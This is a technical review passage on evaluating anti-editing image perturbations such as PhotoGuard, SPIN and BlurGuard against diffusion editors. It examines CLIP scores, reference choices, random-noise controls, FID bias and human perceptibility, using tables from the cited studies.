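CLIP scores can differ from people's judgments even about objects. In Kumari and colleagues' results, Textual Inversion, an earlier way of teaching a generator a new object, had an image alignment of 0.827, well above Custom Diffusion's 0.775. But when people chose which picture better represented the object in the photographs, they preferred Custom Diffusion 51.6 percent of the time, close to an even split. Kumari and colleagues suggest that Textual Inversion overfits to the photographs. A picture that repeats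 a photograph's background or pose can gain image alignment without showing the object more faithfully.

CLIP also loses small details when it shrinks the picture. Many versions reduce every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a face 60 pixels wide in a 512-pixel picture becomes about 26 pixels wide. One common version then divides the image into squares of 32 pixels, so the whole face could fit inside a single square. Faint grain, slightly melted fingers and other mild artefacts may disappear, although a person looking at the full-size picture would see that it was fake. The usual software also crops pictures that aren't square, so damage near the edges may not affect the score.

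Dong and colleagues give an example in which an unedited photograph gets a higher CLIP text alignment score than a correct edit. The edit added a crown, and the text was a detailed description of the intended result, including the crown. They suggest that CLIP measures how closely an image and a text are related overall and is less sensitive to whether one specific detail is present. Most of a long description concerns things the edit should leave alone, so small changes to those could outweigh the added crown.

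One example doesn't show how often this happens. But if a protection stopped the editor from adding the crown and the photograph came back unchanged, text alignment would rise, and the experimenter would record a successful protection as a failure.

Directional similarity might avoid this mistake. For normalised embeddings, its numerator is the edit's gain in similarity to the new caption minus its gain in similarity to the old one. Suppose adding the crown lowers the match with "a man wearing a crown" from 0.27 to 0.26, and the match with "a man" from 0.28 to 0.25. Text alignment falls by 0.01, but the numerator is −0.01 − (−0.03) = 0.02. If the two images have a cosine similarity of 0.92, and so do the two captions, the embeddings in each pair are 0.4 apart and the directional similarity is 0.02/(0.4 × 0.4), or 0.125. The score is positive because the edit lowered the match with the old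 caption more than the match with the new one. Directional similarity still can't measure a detail that neither encoder represents.

### When an attack raises the prompt score

In the DIA tests, Hong and colleagues also measured text alignment for seven protections under each of the nine combinations of inversion and editing methods. Each row name in the table gives the inversion method, which recovers noise from the photograph, followed by the editing method, which applies the prompt. P2P stands for Prompt-to-Prompt and PnP for Plug-and-Play. The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100, and lower is better for the protector. Bold marks cells where the perturbed edits matched the prompt better than the clean edits.

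| Editing method | Clean | PhotoGuard | Glaze | AdvDM | SDS | PID | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, DDIM | 25.71 | 24.64 | 25.51 | 24.52 | 24.21 | 21.21 | 23.46 | 23.46 |
| DDIM, MasaCtrl | 24.95 | 22.89 | 23.85 | 22.32 | 23.13 | 23.82 | 18.31 | 19.32 |
| DDIM, PnP | 26.14 | 24.74 | 26.02 | 23.25 | 23.44 | 25.68 | 20.77 | 18.43 |
| DDIM, P2P | 25.91 | **25.93** | **25.94** | **26.15** | **25.94** | **25.96** | **26.04** | **26.02** |
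| Null-text, P2P | 25.58 | 24.03 | 25.57 | 23.70 | 24.05 | 24.89 | 23.20 | 22.31 |
| Negative-prompt, Proximal | 24.85 | 22.82 | 24.24 | 21.43 | 21.75 | 23.68 | 20.03 | 18.75 |
| Negative-prompt, P2P | 25.46 | 21.69 | 24.10 | 18.99 | 19.86 | 23.22 | 17.49 | 15.06 |
| Direct, Proximal | 25.21 | 21.31 | 23.81 | 18.80 | 19.79 | 22.93 | 17.40 | 14.87 |
| Direct, P2P | 25.83 | **26.04** | **26.68** | **26.29** | 25.75 | **26.94** | **26.06** | **26.31** |

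The attack raised the score in 13 of the 63 cells, all in the rows for DDIM with P2P and Direct with P2P. Hong and colleagues write that clean edits always score lower in these two rows, but SDS with Direct and P2P is an exception. The rises with DDIM and P2P are only 0.01 to 0.24 points and could be chance. Those with Direct and P2P reach 1.11 points, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

Hong and colleagues attribute these results to editing methods so aggressive that they fail to preserve even a clean photograph. If an editor follows the prompt and largely ignores the photograph, a perturbation has little to disrupt. In their supplement, they describe the two rows differently. DDIM with P2P produces pictures that match the prompt but lose the original, while Direct with P2P corrects the denoising path and edits protected images about as well as clean ones. Neither explanation fully accounts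 for a protected image scoring higher than a clean one. The perturbation might weaken the photograph's influence and so strengthen the prompt's, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Counting bold cells is a poor way to rank protections, as the results for a third variant of the attack, DIA-MT, show. DIA-MT lowered the prompt score in all nine rows and DIA-PT in only seven, but in each of those seven DIA-PT lowered it further than DIA-MT did. DIA-PT also damaged the background more, with an average PSNR of 18.2 decibels against 22.0 for DIA-MT.

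More increases appear in the supplement's tests of purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before editing. Eleven of the 42 combinations of protection and purification scored above the clean edits' 25.71. DIA-PT's score rose from 23.46 without purification to 26.30 after the researchers added random noise to the protected images. Noise alone may raise the prompt score, and the clean photographs used for comparison received none, so this result doesn't show that the perturbation helped the editor. Adding the same noise to the clean photographs would show how much of the increase comes from the noise.

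The largest drops are much easier to interpret. With Direct and Proximal, DIA-R lowered the score from 25.21 to 14.87, the lowest value in the table. Hong and colleagues note that CLIP can give high scores to badly distorted images, but argue that a markedly low score is strong evidence of a real mismatch. A low score is therefore better evidence that the protection worked than a high score is that the edit worked.

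### Fooling CLIP itself

An attacker can manipulate CLIP scores, as they can LPIPS, because a neural network computes them. Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to change an image's pixels and raise its average cosine similarity with ten prompts naming famous artworks and their artists. Their objective also kept the ten scores similar and discouraged pixel values outside a set range. Starting from a picture of sunflowers, they produced an image with an average score of nearly 0.66, more than twice what a well-matched picture normally gets. The image scored highest, at 0.709, for the *Mona Lisa*, though it didn't resemble the painting.

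These images show that a poor match can score highly, but they don't show that ordinary protections distort CLIP's scores to the same degree. Chen and colleagues optimised the scored image directly and didn't limit each pixel to a small change. A protector controls x' and can influence the edit y' only through the editor. The risk of distortion is greater for the image alignment of x and x', because CLIP's image encoder then processes the perturbation itself. As with LPIPS, the risk is greatest when a protection method optimises the same score that the experimenter reports.

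Converting an image to greyscale and scoring it again takes little compute and can help detect manipulation. The conversion lowered the scores of the manipulated images by 63.2 percent on average, and those of ordinary images by 8.5 percent. A detector based on this difference reached 91 percent accuracy on Chen and colleagues' test images. They caution that it may work less well where an attack has raised the score only slightly. The detector is also unsuitable for prompts about colour, since removing the colour from a correct edit should lower its score too.

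### When the editor also uses CLIP

Many protection experiments use Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5 as the editor, and both process the prompt with CLIP's text encoder. If the experimenter computes text alignment with the same version of CLIP, the editor and the score may share its faults. For example, if the text encoder barely distinguishes "a man behind a car" from "a car behind a man", the editor may put them in the wrong order and the score may not drop.

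The overlap is only partial, because the editor doesn't contain CLIP's image encoder and uses a separate output for each word or part of a word, whereas the score uses one embedding for the whole prompt. Hong and colleagues' supplement allows a rough check of the overlap's effect, because Stable Diffusion v2.0 and v2.1 use a different text encoder. Clean edits scored 25.71 with v1.4, 25.80 with v2.0 and 24.58 with v2.1. If the original CLIP computed these scores, sharing its text encoder gave v1.4 no consistent advantage. A small advantage could still exist, since the models differ in other ways.

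When the editor and the CLIP score share a text encoder, the errors the score can miss matter more than the effect on its average. A perturbation that makes the editor confuse two objects' colours or positions could spoil the adversary's edit without lowering the text alignment score. To catch such cases, an experimenter can add a score from a model with a different text encoder, or ask people a specific question about each edit, such as whether the man is wearing a crown.

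## Against what should an edited output be scored?

Most researchers compare a perturbed edit with the clean edit made from the same seed. Others compare it with the unperturbed source photograph, the prompt or a whole collection of images. The same attack can look successful against one reference and counterproductive against another. Almost any change to a photograph alters the edit somewhat, so the score should also be compared with a baseline of random noise of the same budget, and only the effect beyond that baseline should be attributed to the attack.

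### The clean edit

PhotoGuard compared y' with y, and most later protections do the same. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) uses this comparison as the attack's objective, searching for the perturbation that maximises the difference between the two edits. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026), which studies the effect of an editor shrinking a protected photograph, reports the mean LPIPS between the two edits over 160 photographs. Even Nasery and colleagues describe an ineffective edit as one far from the clean edit, although their own perturbation causes a refusal, so there is no edit to compare with the clean one.

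With paired seeds, this reference has a known zero point, so anything the attack changes counts towards the score.

But the clean edit is only one of many pictures that would satisfy the prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay*, their paper on FaceLock, a protection for portraits. The prompt asks for a hat. One defence stops the edit, and its output has a PSNR of 16.44 decibels and an SSIM of 0.869 against the clean edit. Another defence fails, and the person ends up in a green hat, but its output scores 11.60 decibels and 0.746. Lower scores are meant to indicate better protection, so both metrics rank the failed defence higher, largely because its hat is a different colour from the one in the clean edit. Wang and colleagues recommend LPIPS, which may be less sensitive to the colour but still compares the output with one particular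 hat.

The reference can also be a clean edit made with a different prompt. Shen, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *TarPro*, want to block sexual and violent content while leaving harmless edits alone. If a prompt asks for a comic-book style with added gore, their reference is the clean edit for the comic-book style alone. Successful protection should therefore produce high PSNR and SSIM, whereas lower scores usually indicate success.

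On InstructPix2Pix, TarPro scored 24.51 decibels by this measure and EditShield, an earlier protection that shifts the photograph's latent, scored 14.81. A safety classifier found forbidden content in 49.35 percent of the edits that EditShield was meant to prevent, compared with 49.34 percent without protection and 9.85 percent with TarPro. The PhotoGuard convention would still rank EditShield higher, because its decibel score is lower.

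### The source photograph

Xue and Chen scored clean and perturbed edits against the original picture with SSIM, LPIPS and image alignment, and reported the differences. They tested latent diffusion models and pixel-space models, which denoise pixels directly and have no encoder to attack. The table gives their results with a budget of 16/255, with the clean edit's score first in each cell.

| Editor | Type | SSIM with source | LPIPS from source | Image alignment with source |
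|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | latent | 0.68 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.68 | 0.92 → 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | latent | 0.73 → 0.37 | 0.20 → 0.62 | 0.94 → 0.78 |
| DiT | latent | 0.37 → 0.26 | 0.44 → 0.70 | 0.74 → 0.63 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixel | 0.66 → 0.57 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | pixel | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.86 → 0.87 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | pixel | 0.84 → 0.76 | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

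The clean score is essential when edits are scored against their sources. DiT's clean edits have an SSIM of 0.37 with their sources, the same as Stable Diffusion v1.5's edits after the attack. If a paper reported only the perturbed score, an ordinary DiT edit could look like a successful protection.

The attack worked on all three latent models and grew stronger as the budget increased. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, it lowered SSIM by 0.13 at 4/255, 0.24 at 8/255 and 0.34 at 16/255. It barely affected pixel-space models at the two smaller budgets. Xue and Chen conclude that the encoder is the weak point of latent models.

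The results for the second stage of DeepFloyd IF are harder to interpret. At 16/255, image alignment rose from 0.91 to 0.95, suggesting that the perturbation kept the edit closer to the source, but SSIM and LPIPS both indicated that the edit was further from it. One possible explanation is that the editor preserved the scene but also let through some of the added noise. Faint noise would have little effect on the CLIP score but would change SSIM and LPIPS. The test was also easier for this model than for the others. It turns a 64-by-64 picture into a 256-by-256 one, and Xue and Chen perturbed only the larger picture it was editing, so the model still had a clean small copy as input. The other two pixel-space models had no such copy and also changed little, so the broader conclusion doesn't depend on this case.

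Because each edit gets its own score, this reference also suits editors that don't expose a seed.

The disadvantage is that two edits can be equally far from the source and still have nothing in common. For the root-mean-square pixel error d, the triangle inequality gives

|d(y', x) − d(y, x)| ≤ d(y', y)

Suppose the edits made with and without the attack each differ from the source by 40 levels, which is a PSNR of 16.1 decibels. Their scores are equal, but the edits may be identical or as much as 80 levels apart (10.1 decibels). A large difference in pixel error from the source therefore proves that the attack changed the edit, but equal errors don't prove that it had no effect.

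The source is the natural reference when the owner cares whether something from the photograph survives. In the FaceLock experiments, Wang and colleagues used a face-recognition network to measure how closely the person in each edit resembled the person in the source. Similarity averaged 0.833 for clean edits, 0.590 under PhotoGuard's encoder attack and 0.315 under FaceLock. Another method, the VAE attack, raised it slightly to 0.846. Compared with the clean edits, the VAE attack's edits had a PSNR of 19.40 dB and an LPIPS of 0.251, so the attack changed the pictures without making the person less recognisable.

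### The prompt

Comparing an edit with its prompt avoids treating any single picture as the right answer. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, express the effect of a protection as a percentage of the clean edit's score:

change = [A(y', c) − A(y, c)] / A(y, c)

where A is a measure of how well an image fits a text. They used two such measures, CLIPScore and PAC-S++, a related score whose training also included generated examples. They protected photographs from the Flickr8k collection with PhotoGuard and edited them with Stable Diffusion v1.5 using five seeds. Some prompts changed a few details of the photograph's caption, and others described an unrelated scene.

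On average, edits of protected photographs fitted the prompt better than edits of clean ones, on both scores and for both types of prompt. The protected photograph's edit fitted at least as well as the clean one's in 54 to 62 percent of cases when the prompt was close to the caption, and in 62 to 68 percent when it was unrelated. On a different collection of photographs, with prompts that asked for an artistic style, the share was 78 percent by CLIPScore.

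These percentages include ties, so an attack that did nothing would get 100 percent, since paired seeds would leave every score unchanged. A perturbation that moved scores up and down at random would get about 50 percent. The 54 percent is therefore weak evidence that protection helps the adversary, though it's also a poor result for a method meant to lower the scores. The 78 percent is much harder to explain as random movement.

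Tang and colleagues suggest that the editor replaces noisy areas with new content based on the prompt, so a perturbation gives the prompt more influence on the output. If they are right, plain random noise should also raise the score, and the adversarial pattern would matter less than the presence of noise.

### A whole set of images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two collections of images instead of two images. A classification network called Inception turns every image into a list of 2,048 features. The calculation summarises each collection by the mean of its features, μ or ν, and by a covariance matrix, A or B, which records how the features vary together. Then

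FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr((A^{1/2} B A^{1/2})^{1/2})

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If one collection has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other has 13 and 6, FID is 9 + 16 = 25. Identical collections score 0.

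FID doesn't depend on which edit came from which photograph. If an editor gave each photograph in a collection the edit meant for another, the collection of edits would be the same and FID would be zero, although every edit would be wrong. Pairing the seeds can't fix this, because FID never compares the two edits of the same photograph.

FID also needs a lot of images. An estimate from a small sample tends to be too high, because random errors in the sample means and covariances add to the distance. In *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), two samples whose distance should have been close to zero scored about 8.1 with 10,000 images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that for d features and n images, the bias of the usual estimate can be as large as a multiple of d²/n. In some of their tests on real image generators, the usual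 estimate was noticeably above the corrected ones even with 300,000 images.

If the bias is roughly a/n for some constant a, an experimenter can remove most of it without knowing a. One simple method splits N images into a third and two thirds, computes FID on each part, and subtracts the smaller part's FID from twice the larger part's. The bias terms are 2a/(2N/3) and a/(N/3), which are equal and cancel. Chen and colleagues develop more accurate corrections, which they tested with 10,000 to 50,000 images, but few studies of protective perturbations produce that many edits.

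Using the same number of images for every method doesn't make a comparison of FID or Inception Scores fair. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) shows that the bias in both scores depends on the model. Two generators with the same architecture swapped places in the ranking when the number of images changed.

*Demystifying MMD GANs* proposes an alternative to FID, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses the same features and has an unbiased estimator. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compares FID and KID on the same sets of medical images. With 50 images, FID was a median of 29 percent higher than with 600, while KID showed no such rise. But KID also ignores pairing, and an unbiased estimate from 50 images can still be far off in any one experiment.

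Protection papers compute FID against at least two different references. Salman and colleagues compared 60 perturbed edits with 60 clean ones and got 130.6 for the encoder attack and 167.6 for the diffusion attack. They take values far from zero as a sign that the edits differ, but random noise scored 82.57, and 60 images are far too few to estimate how 2,048 features vary together. Xue and Chen instead compared Stable Diffusion's edits with their test collection of 400 cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits. On v1.4, clean edits scored 44 and perturbed ones 225 at 16/255. In the same paper's tests of methods for removing perturbations, edits of unprotected pictures scored 166. Readers can therefore interpret an FID only alongside the clean score from the same experiment.

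### When the editor returns the photograph unchanged

Abdel Magid and colleagues' protection tries to make the editor copy its input. A perfect version would score very differently against the source picture than against the clean edit. In Xue and Chen's test of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the clean edits had an LPIPS of 0.22 from their sources and an image alignment of 0.92. If a new attack made the editor return every source picture exactly, its outputs would match the sources perfectly but would score 0.22 and 0.92 against the clean edits.

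LPIPS against the source would fall from 0.22 to 0, and image alignment with the source would rise from 0.92 to 1. FID against the test collection would fall from 44 to 0. Xue and Chen count changes in these directions as failure, so the attack would seem worse than no protection.

If the output is scored against the prompt, the attack would normally count as a success, because the text alignment score would fall to that of an unedited photograph. The exceptions are cases like the crown described earlier, where CLIP scores the unedited picture higher than the edited one.

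Scoring the output against the clean edit, as in the earlier tie example, would only measure how much change the adversary asked for. LPIPS would be 0.22, which is low for a protection, but it would be much higher if the prompts had asked for bigger changes.

Three references together can usually distinguish a copy from the other outputs an editor might return, but no single reference can. The table shows the expected results, and its last two columns compare the perturbed edit's score with the clean edit's.

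| What the editor returns | Similarity to the clean edit | Similarity to the source | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same edit | perfect | same | same |
| The photograph, unchanged | depends on the requested edit | higher | lower |
| A different but valid edit | lower | about the same | about the same |
| A new scene with a stranger in it | lower | lower | same or higher |
| An unusable picture | lower | lower | usually lower |

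Whether the second and fourth outcomes count as successes depends on what the owner fears.

### How much does random noise change an edit?

Even a harmless perturbation gives the editor a slightly different input, and many denoising steps can amplify the difference. To measure this effect, Salman and colleagues used a control: they added uniform random noise of the same intensity as their attacks to the photographs, edited the noisy versions and scored the results in the same way. The table shows the average over 60 edits, plus or minus one standard deviation, with the clean edit as the reference.

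| Added to the photograph | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 19.21 ± 4.00 dB | 0.75 ± 0.13 |
| Encoder attack | 14.91 ± 2.78 dB | 0.58 ± 0.11 |
| Diffusion attack | 13.58 ± 2.23 dB | 0.50 ± 0.09 |

Salman and colleagues describe the edits of the noisy photographs as "almost identical" to the clean ones, but their PSNR of 19.21 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of 28 levels out of 255. A difference that large would be terrible between a photograph and its protected version, but an ineffective perturbation apparently produces it between two edits.

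Both attacks clearly had a larger effect than random noise, which served as the control. The encoder attack lowered PSNR by 4.30 decibels more than the noise did, and the diffusion attack by 5.63 decibels more, so their typical squared errors were about 2.7 and 3.7 times that of the noise. SSIM fell from 1 by 0.25 with random noise and by 0.50 with the diffusion attack, so reporting only the 0.50 would double the effect that the control supports.

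Salman and colleagues also included the noise in their comparison with the prompt. Xue and Chen's table has no such control, so some of its smaller changes remain unexplained. For example, random noise might cause just as large a drop in SSIM as the one from 0.84 to 0.76 on the second stage of DeepFloyd IF.

### Reporting the gain over the control

Gu and colleagues also report scores for a random perturbation with a budget of 8/255. Subtracting these from their scores for established methods changes how effective those methods appear. In the table, "gain" is the improvement over random noise on the same editor, and the reference is again the clean edit.

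| Editor and perturbation | PSNR | Gain | LPIPS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 3** | | | | |
| Random noise | 20.78 dB | – | 0.280 | – |
| EditShield | 19.88 dB | 0.90 dB | 0.318 | 0.038 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 18.96 dB | 1.82 dB | 0.325 | 0.045 |
| SPIN | 11.20 dB | 9.58 dB | 0.673 | 0.393 |
| **InstructPix2Pix** | | | | |
| Random noise | 19.84 dB | – | 0.195 | – |
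| EditShield | 16.06 dB | 3.78 dB | 0.420 | 0.225 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 13.93 dB | 5.91 dB | 0.559 | 0.364 |
| SPIN | 10.93 dB | 8.91 dB | 0.697 | 0.502 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, EditShield did little more than random noise, whereas its gain over noise on InstructPix2Pix was substantial. Its LPIPS on Stable Diffusion 3 is almost half of SPIN's, which by itself would suggest weaker but still useful protection, but its gain over random noise is less than a tenth of SPIN's. By PSNR, its typical squared error is only 23 percent above that of the noise.

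The control's scores differ between the editors. Random noise disturbed InstructPix2Pix more than Stable Diffusion 3 by PSNR, but less by LPIPS. Each editor therefore needs its own control, and so does each set of prompts. When Gu and colleagues tried instructions that the protections hadn't been built for, EditShield's scores on Stable Diffusion 3 weakened to 20.64 decibels and 0.295, nearly the same as the noise scores in the table. The noise was scored on the original instructions, though, so EditShield's exact gain over noise on the new ones is unknown. Gu and colleagues also report an immunization success rate for the protections, but not for random noise.

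The most informative calculation takes the gain separately for each photograph. Let r be random noise and y_r = G(x + r, c; s) the edit of the noisy photograph, with the same prompt and seed as the other two edits. The gains are

PSNR gain = PSNR(y_r, y) − PSNR(y', y)

LPIPS gain = LPIPS(y', y) − LPIPS(y_r, y)

and a positive value favours the attack in both. Some photographs are much easier to disrupt than others, as the standard deviation of 4 decibels for random noise in PhotoGuard's table suggests. Subtracting within each photograph removes much of that variation from the comparison. The paper can then give the average gain with its standard error, along with the share of photographs on which the attack did no better than noise. Since one draw of noise may be unusually disruptive, averaging over several draws per photograph makes the control steadier.

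For scores against the source or the prompt, the baseline is the edit of the noisy photograph rather than the clean edit. If text alignment is 0.26 for the clean edit, 0.25 for the noisy one and 0.22 for the perturbed one, the attack lowers alignment by 0.03 rather than 0.04.

Perturbations with the same budget can differ in strength. Uniform noise within 8/255 gives a PSNR of about 34.8 decibels between the photograph and the noisy version. PhotoGuard's encoder attack gave 31.71 decibels in Gu and colleagues' tests, or about twice the squared error of uniform noise, because optimised perturbations often push many pixels to the limit. Part of PhotoGuard's small gain on Stable Diffusion 3 could come from the stronger perturbation.

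A stricter control shuffles the positions of the attack's own pixel changes. This destroys the pattern but keeps every value, so the budget and squared error stay the same, apart from any clipping at black or white. Shuffling also turns a smooth perturbation into fine grain, which the editor's encoder may treat differently. Mirroring the perturbation from left to right keeps both the values and the smoothness. However, some perturbations work on almost any photograph, and a mirrored copy of one may still be an effective attack, so a small gain over the mirrored version wouldn't by itself show that the original is weak.

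## How is visible damage weighed against disruption?

A stronger perturbation usually disrupts the editor more, but it is also easier to see. In the extreme case, posting a plain grey rectangle instead of the photograph would defeat every edit and change the results enormously, but it would leave nothing worth posting. Comparing two methods by their edit scores is therefore fair only if their perturbations are about equally visible, or if the more disruptive method is also the less visible one.

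Researchers usually try to ensure this by giving every method the same perturbation budget, but methods use that budget very differently.

### Equal budgets, unequal damage

Gu and colleagues compared protected photographs with the originals at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives their results for six methods, and its last column adds the LPIPS between edits of the clean and perturbed photographs on Stable Diffusion 3. AdvDM increases the editor's error in predicting noise, Mist also attacks the encoder, and SIFM, Dong and colleagues' method, disturbs features inside the editor.

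| Method | Input PSNR ↑ | Input SSIM ↑ | Input LPIPS ↓ | LPIPS between edits ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 31.71 dB | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.325 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 33.24 dB | 0.847 | 0.184 | 0.395 |
| Mist | 33.23 dB | 0.843 | 0.161 | 0.525 |
| AdvDM | 33.69 dB | 0.851 | 0.156 | 0.539 |
| SIFM | 34.75 dB | 0.884 | 0.128 | 0.499 |
| SPIN | 35.44 dB | 0.895 | 0.119 | 0.673 |

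At the same budget, PhotoGuard's encoder attack has about 2.4 times the squared error of SPIN. It has the worst PSNR in the table but the best LPIPS. Compared with PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, its PSNR is 1.5 decibels lower, which suggests more visible damage, but its LPIPS is half as large, which suggests less. A reader can't tell from these scores which of the two attacks damages the photograph more visibly.

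SPIN disrupts the edits most, and it is less visible than every other method on all three input scores, except that the encoder attack beats it on LPIPS. Greater visibility therefore can't explain most of its advantage. AdvDM and SIFM are harder to compare because AdvDM changes the edits more but SIFM is less visible on all three scores. AdvDM might lose its lead if its budget were cut until the two were equally visible.

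PSNR and LPIPS gave opposite rankings of PhotoGuard's two attacks in each of two studies, and both rankings flipped between the studies. Lee and colleagues ran both attacks at 16/255 against Stable Diffusion v1.5. The encoder attack had the better PSNR (28.67 decibels against 27.78) but the worse LPIPS (0.471 against 0.428). Gu and colleagues found the reverse on both scores. The experiments used different budgets, editors and photographs, and any of these could have caused the reversal.

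Lee and colleagues also compared methods at unequal budgets. They gave their own protection, a single pattern that works on any photograph, a budget of 10/255, and gave 16/255 to methods that compute a new perturbation for each photograph. One of these rivals, Semantic Attack, was less visible despite its larger budget, with a PSNR of 30.82 decibels against 29.41 and an LPIPS of 0.301 against 0.355, although Lee and colleagues describe their smaller budget as a handicap. These PSNR values correspond to typical pixel changes of 8.6 levels out of a permitted 10 for the universal pattern and 7.3 out of 16 for Semantic Attack. The universal pattern did beat both PhotoGuard attacks on PSNR and LPIPS, for the inputs as well as the edits, so the comparison with PhotoGuard holds.

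Visibility also varies between images when the method and budget stay the same. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the LPIPS between clean and perturbed images averages 0.09 (standard deviation 0.07) at a budget of 8/255 and 0.24 (standard deviation 0.13) at 16/255. *RAID* does not call even the weakest perturbations imperceptible, because a low LPIPS indicates low measured distortion but does not establish what people can see.

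### What people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested the usual measures on people. The p-norm of a perturbation is

‖δ‖_p = (Σ |δ_i|^p)^(1/p)

PSNR depends on the 2-norm, while the perturbation budget limits the ∞-norm, the largest single change. Sen and colleagues had participants strengthen a perturbation to a clean photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, step by step, until they could just see a difference. Participants could return to the original at any time. Each photograph had ten kinds of perturbation, including two standard attacks on a classifier. The researchers analysed answers from 42 of the 68 participants, excluding those who failed any of four attention checks.

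If a measure matches human vision, every just-noticeable version of a photograph should lie at the same distance from the original. No p-norm passed this test. In the cat photograph, people noticed a change to a small rectangle at a median of 35 levels and a change to a larger one at 12, so no single budget marks the limit of visibility. When 288 red values were changed, people noticed at a median of 62 levels if the values were scattered over the picture, but at 37 if they surrounded the cat's eyes. At equal strength, both patterns have the same p-norm for every p, so this result counts against all p-norms. SSIM failed a similar test on the panda photograph.

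The macaw results show that PSNR can be a very misleading measure of visible damage. A PGD attack became noticeable at a median 2-norm of 1,049, or 42.0 decibels for a picture of this size. Moving every pixel value by the same amount towards mid-grey became noticeable only at 4,402, or 29.5 decibels. The protections in Gu and colleagues' table fall between 31.7 and 35.4 decibels. If their patterns are as conspicuous as this PGD attack, an attentive viewer with the original for comparison would notice all of them.

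The 3-norm fitted the answers best. It gives large changes more weight than PSNR does, but unlike the budget it still counts the small ones. Its value still varied considerably between the just-noticeable images. Sen and colleagues also tested the distance between features in the last hidden layer of Inception, the classifier under attack, though they didn't test LPIPS. On the macaw, the median distance was 13.6 for just-noticeable PGD noise and 1.8 for just-noticeable red dots. A feature distance can therefore greatly exaggerate how visible adversarial noise is, at least when the features come from the network that the noise targets.

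LPIPS did much better in a larger study, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020). Crowdworkers saw a photograph and its perturbed version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and answered whether the two were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, which covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, including pixel noise, small spatial warps and recolouring. Two of the attacks searched for the most damaging image within a fixed LPIPS distance. When the images were identical, workers answered "different" only 4.1 percent of the time.

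For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS with the share of image pairs that workers called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated more strongly with the workers' answers than the 2-norm did.

This is good evidence for using LPIPS to compare different kinds of perturbation, but the correlation describes averages over many photographs, so LPIPS may still be inaccurate for a particular one. The attacks also targeted classifiers, and the correlation might be weaker for perturbations aimed at an editor. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of LPIPS without the fitted channel weights and with a square root at the end, so a threshold from their study doesn't apply to ordinary LPIPS values.

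*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports a smaller test in which twenty people each picked the five images closest to an original from up to twenty perturbed versions. They largely agreed with each other, but their choices differed from the ranking by 1-norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

### Hiding the change in colour

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-I2V*, argue that PSNR and SSIM understate the image quality of their method, which protects photographs against models that turn a picture into a video. The method first converts the photograph to L\*a\*b\*, a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour (green to red and blue to yellow). It perturbs only the two colour channels, then converts the result back to red, green and blue. A second stage perturbs the picture's coarser patterns. Vu and colleagues expect people to overlook small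 shifts in colour, but these shifts still lower PSNR and SSIM because they change the red, green and blue values.

Sen and colleagues' panda results give this some support. People noticed changes to 288 red values at a median of 57.5 levels, but when the 288 changes were spread across all three channels of 96 pixels, they noticed them at 31. Changing all three channels together mainly alters lightness.

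Vu and colleagues' own scores are less encouraging. Among the six methods they compared at 16/255, theirs had the lowest SSIM (0.80) and the second-lowest PSNR (32.2 decibels). Its LPIPS was third best, as one might expect if SSIM and PSNR understated its image quality. But that LPIPS, 0.200, is close to those of four of the five other methods, which range from 0.191 to 0.206, so it isn't evidence that the method's changes are harder to see. Its LPIPS may also be higher than necessary, because the published objective rewards a larger LPIPS between the photograph and its protected version.

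The argument about colour also applies to only part of the perturbation, since the second stage can change lightness too. As the algorithm is printed, that stage also removes some of the photograph's own fine detail, as far as the budget allows, which would lower SSIM for reasons unrelated to colour. The colour changes may well be hard to see, but much of the disruption depends on the second stage. In a test with a simpler objective, faces in the generated videos had a similarity to the original person of 0.672 with the colour stage alone and 0.582 with both stages, where a lower score means better protection. An ordinary perturbation of red, green and blue also scored 0.582.

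### Reshaping the noise

Kim and colleagues want the noise to blend into the photograph's own mixture of coarse and fine patterns. In a typical photograph, most of the variation is in coarse patterns, such as the gradual darkening of a sky, and little is in fine grain. BlurGuard measures the surplus of fine grain that protections add. It splits the picture into frequency bands, from coarse to fine, and computes the power in each band before and after protection. Its penalty is the largest mismatch in any band:

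max_b |log(P'_b / P_b)|

where P_b is the power of band b in the photograph and P'_b its power in the protected version. BlurGuard first chooses how strongly to blur the noise in each region so that this penalty is small. It then keeps those settings fixed while it computes the perturbation.

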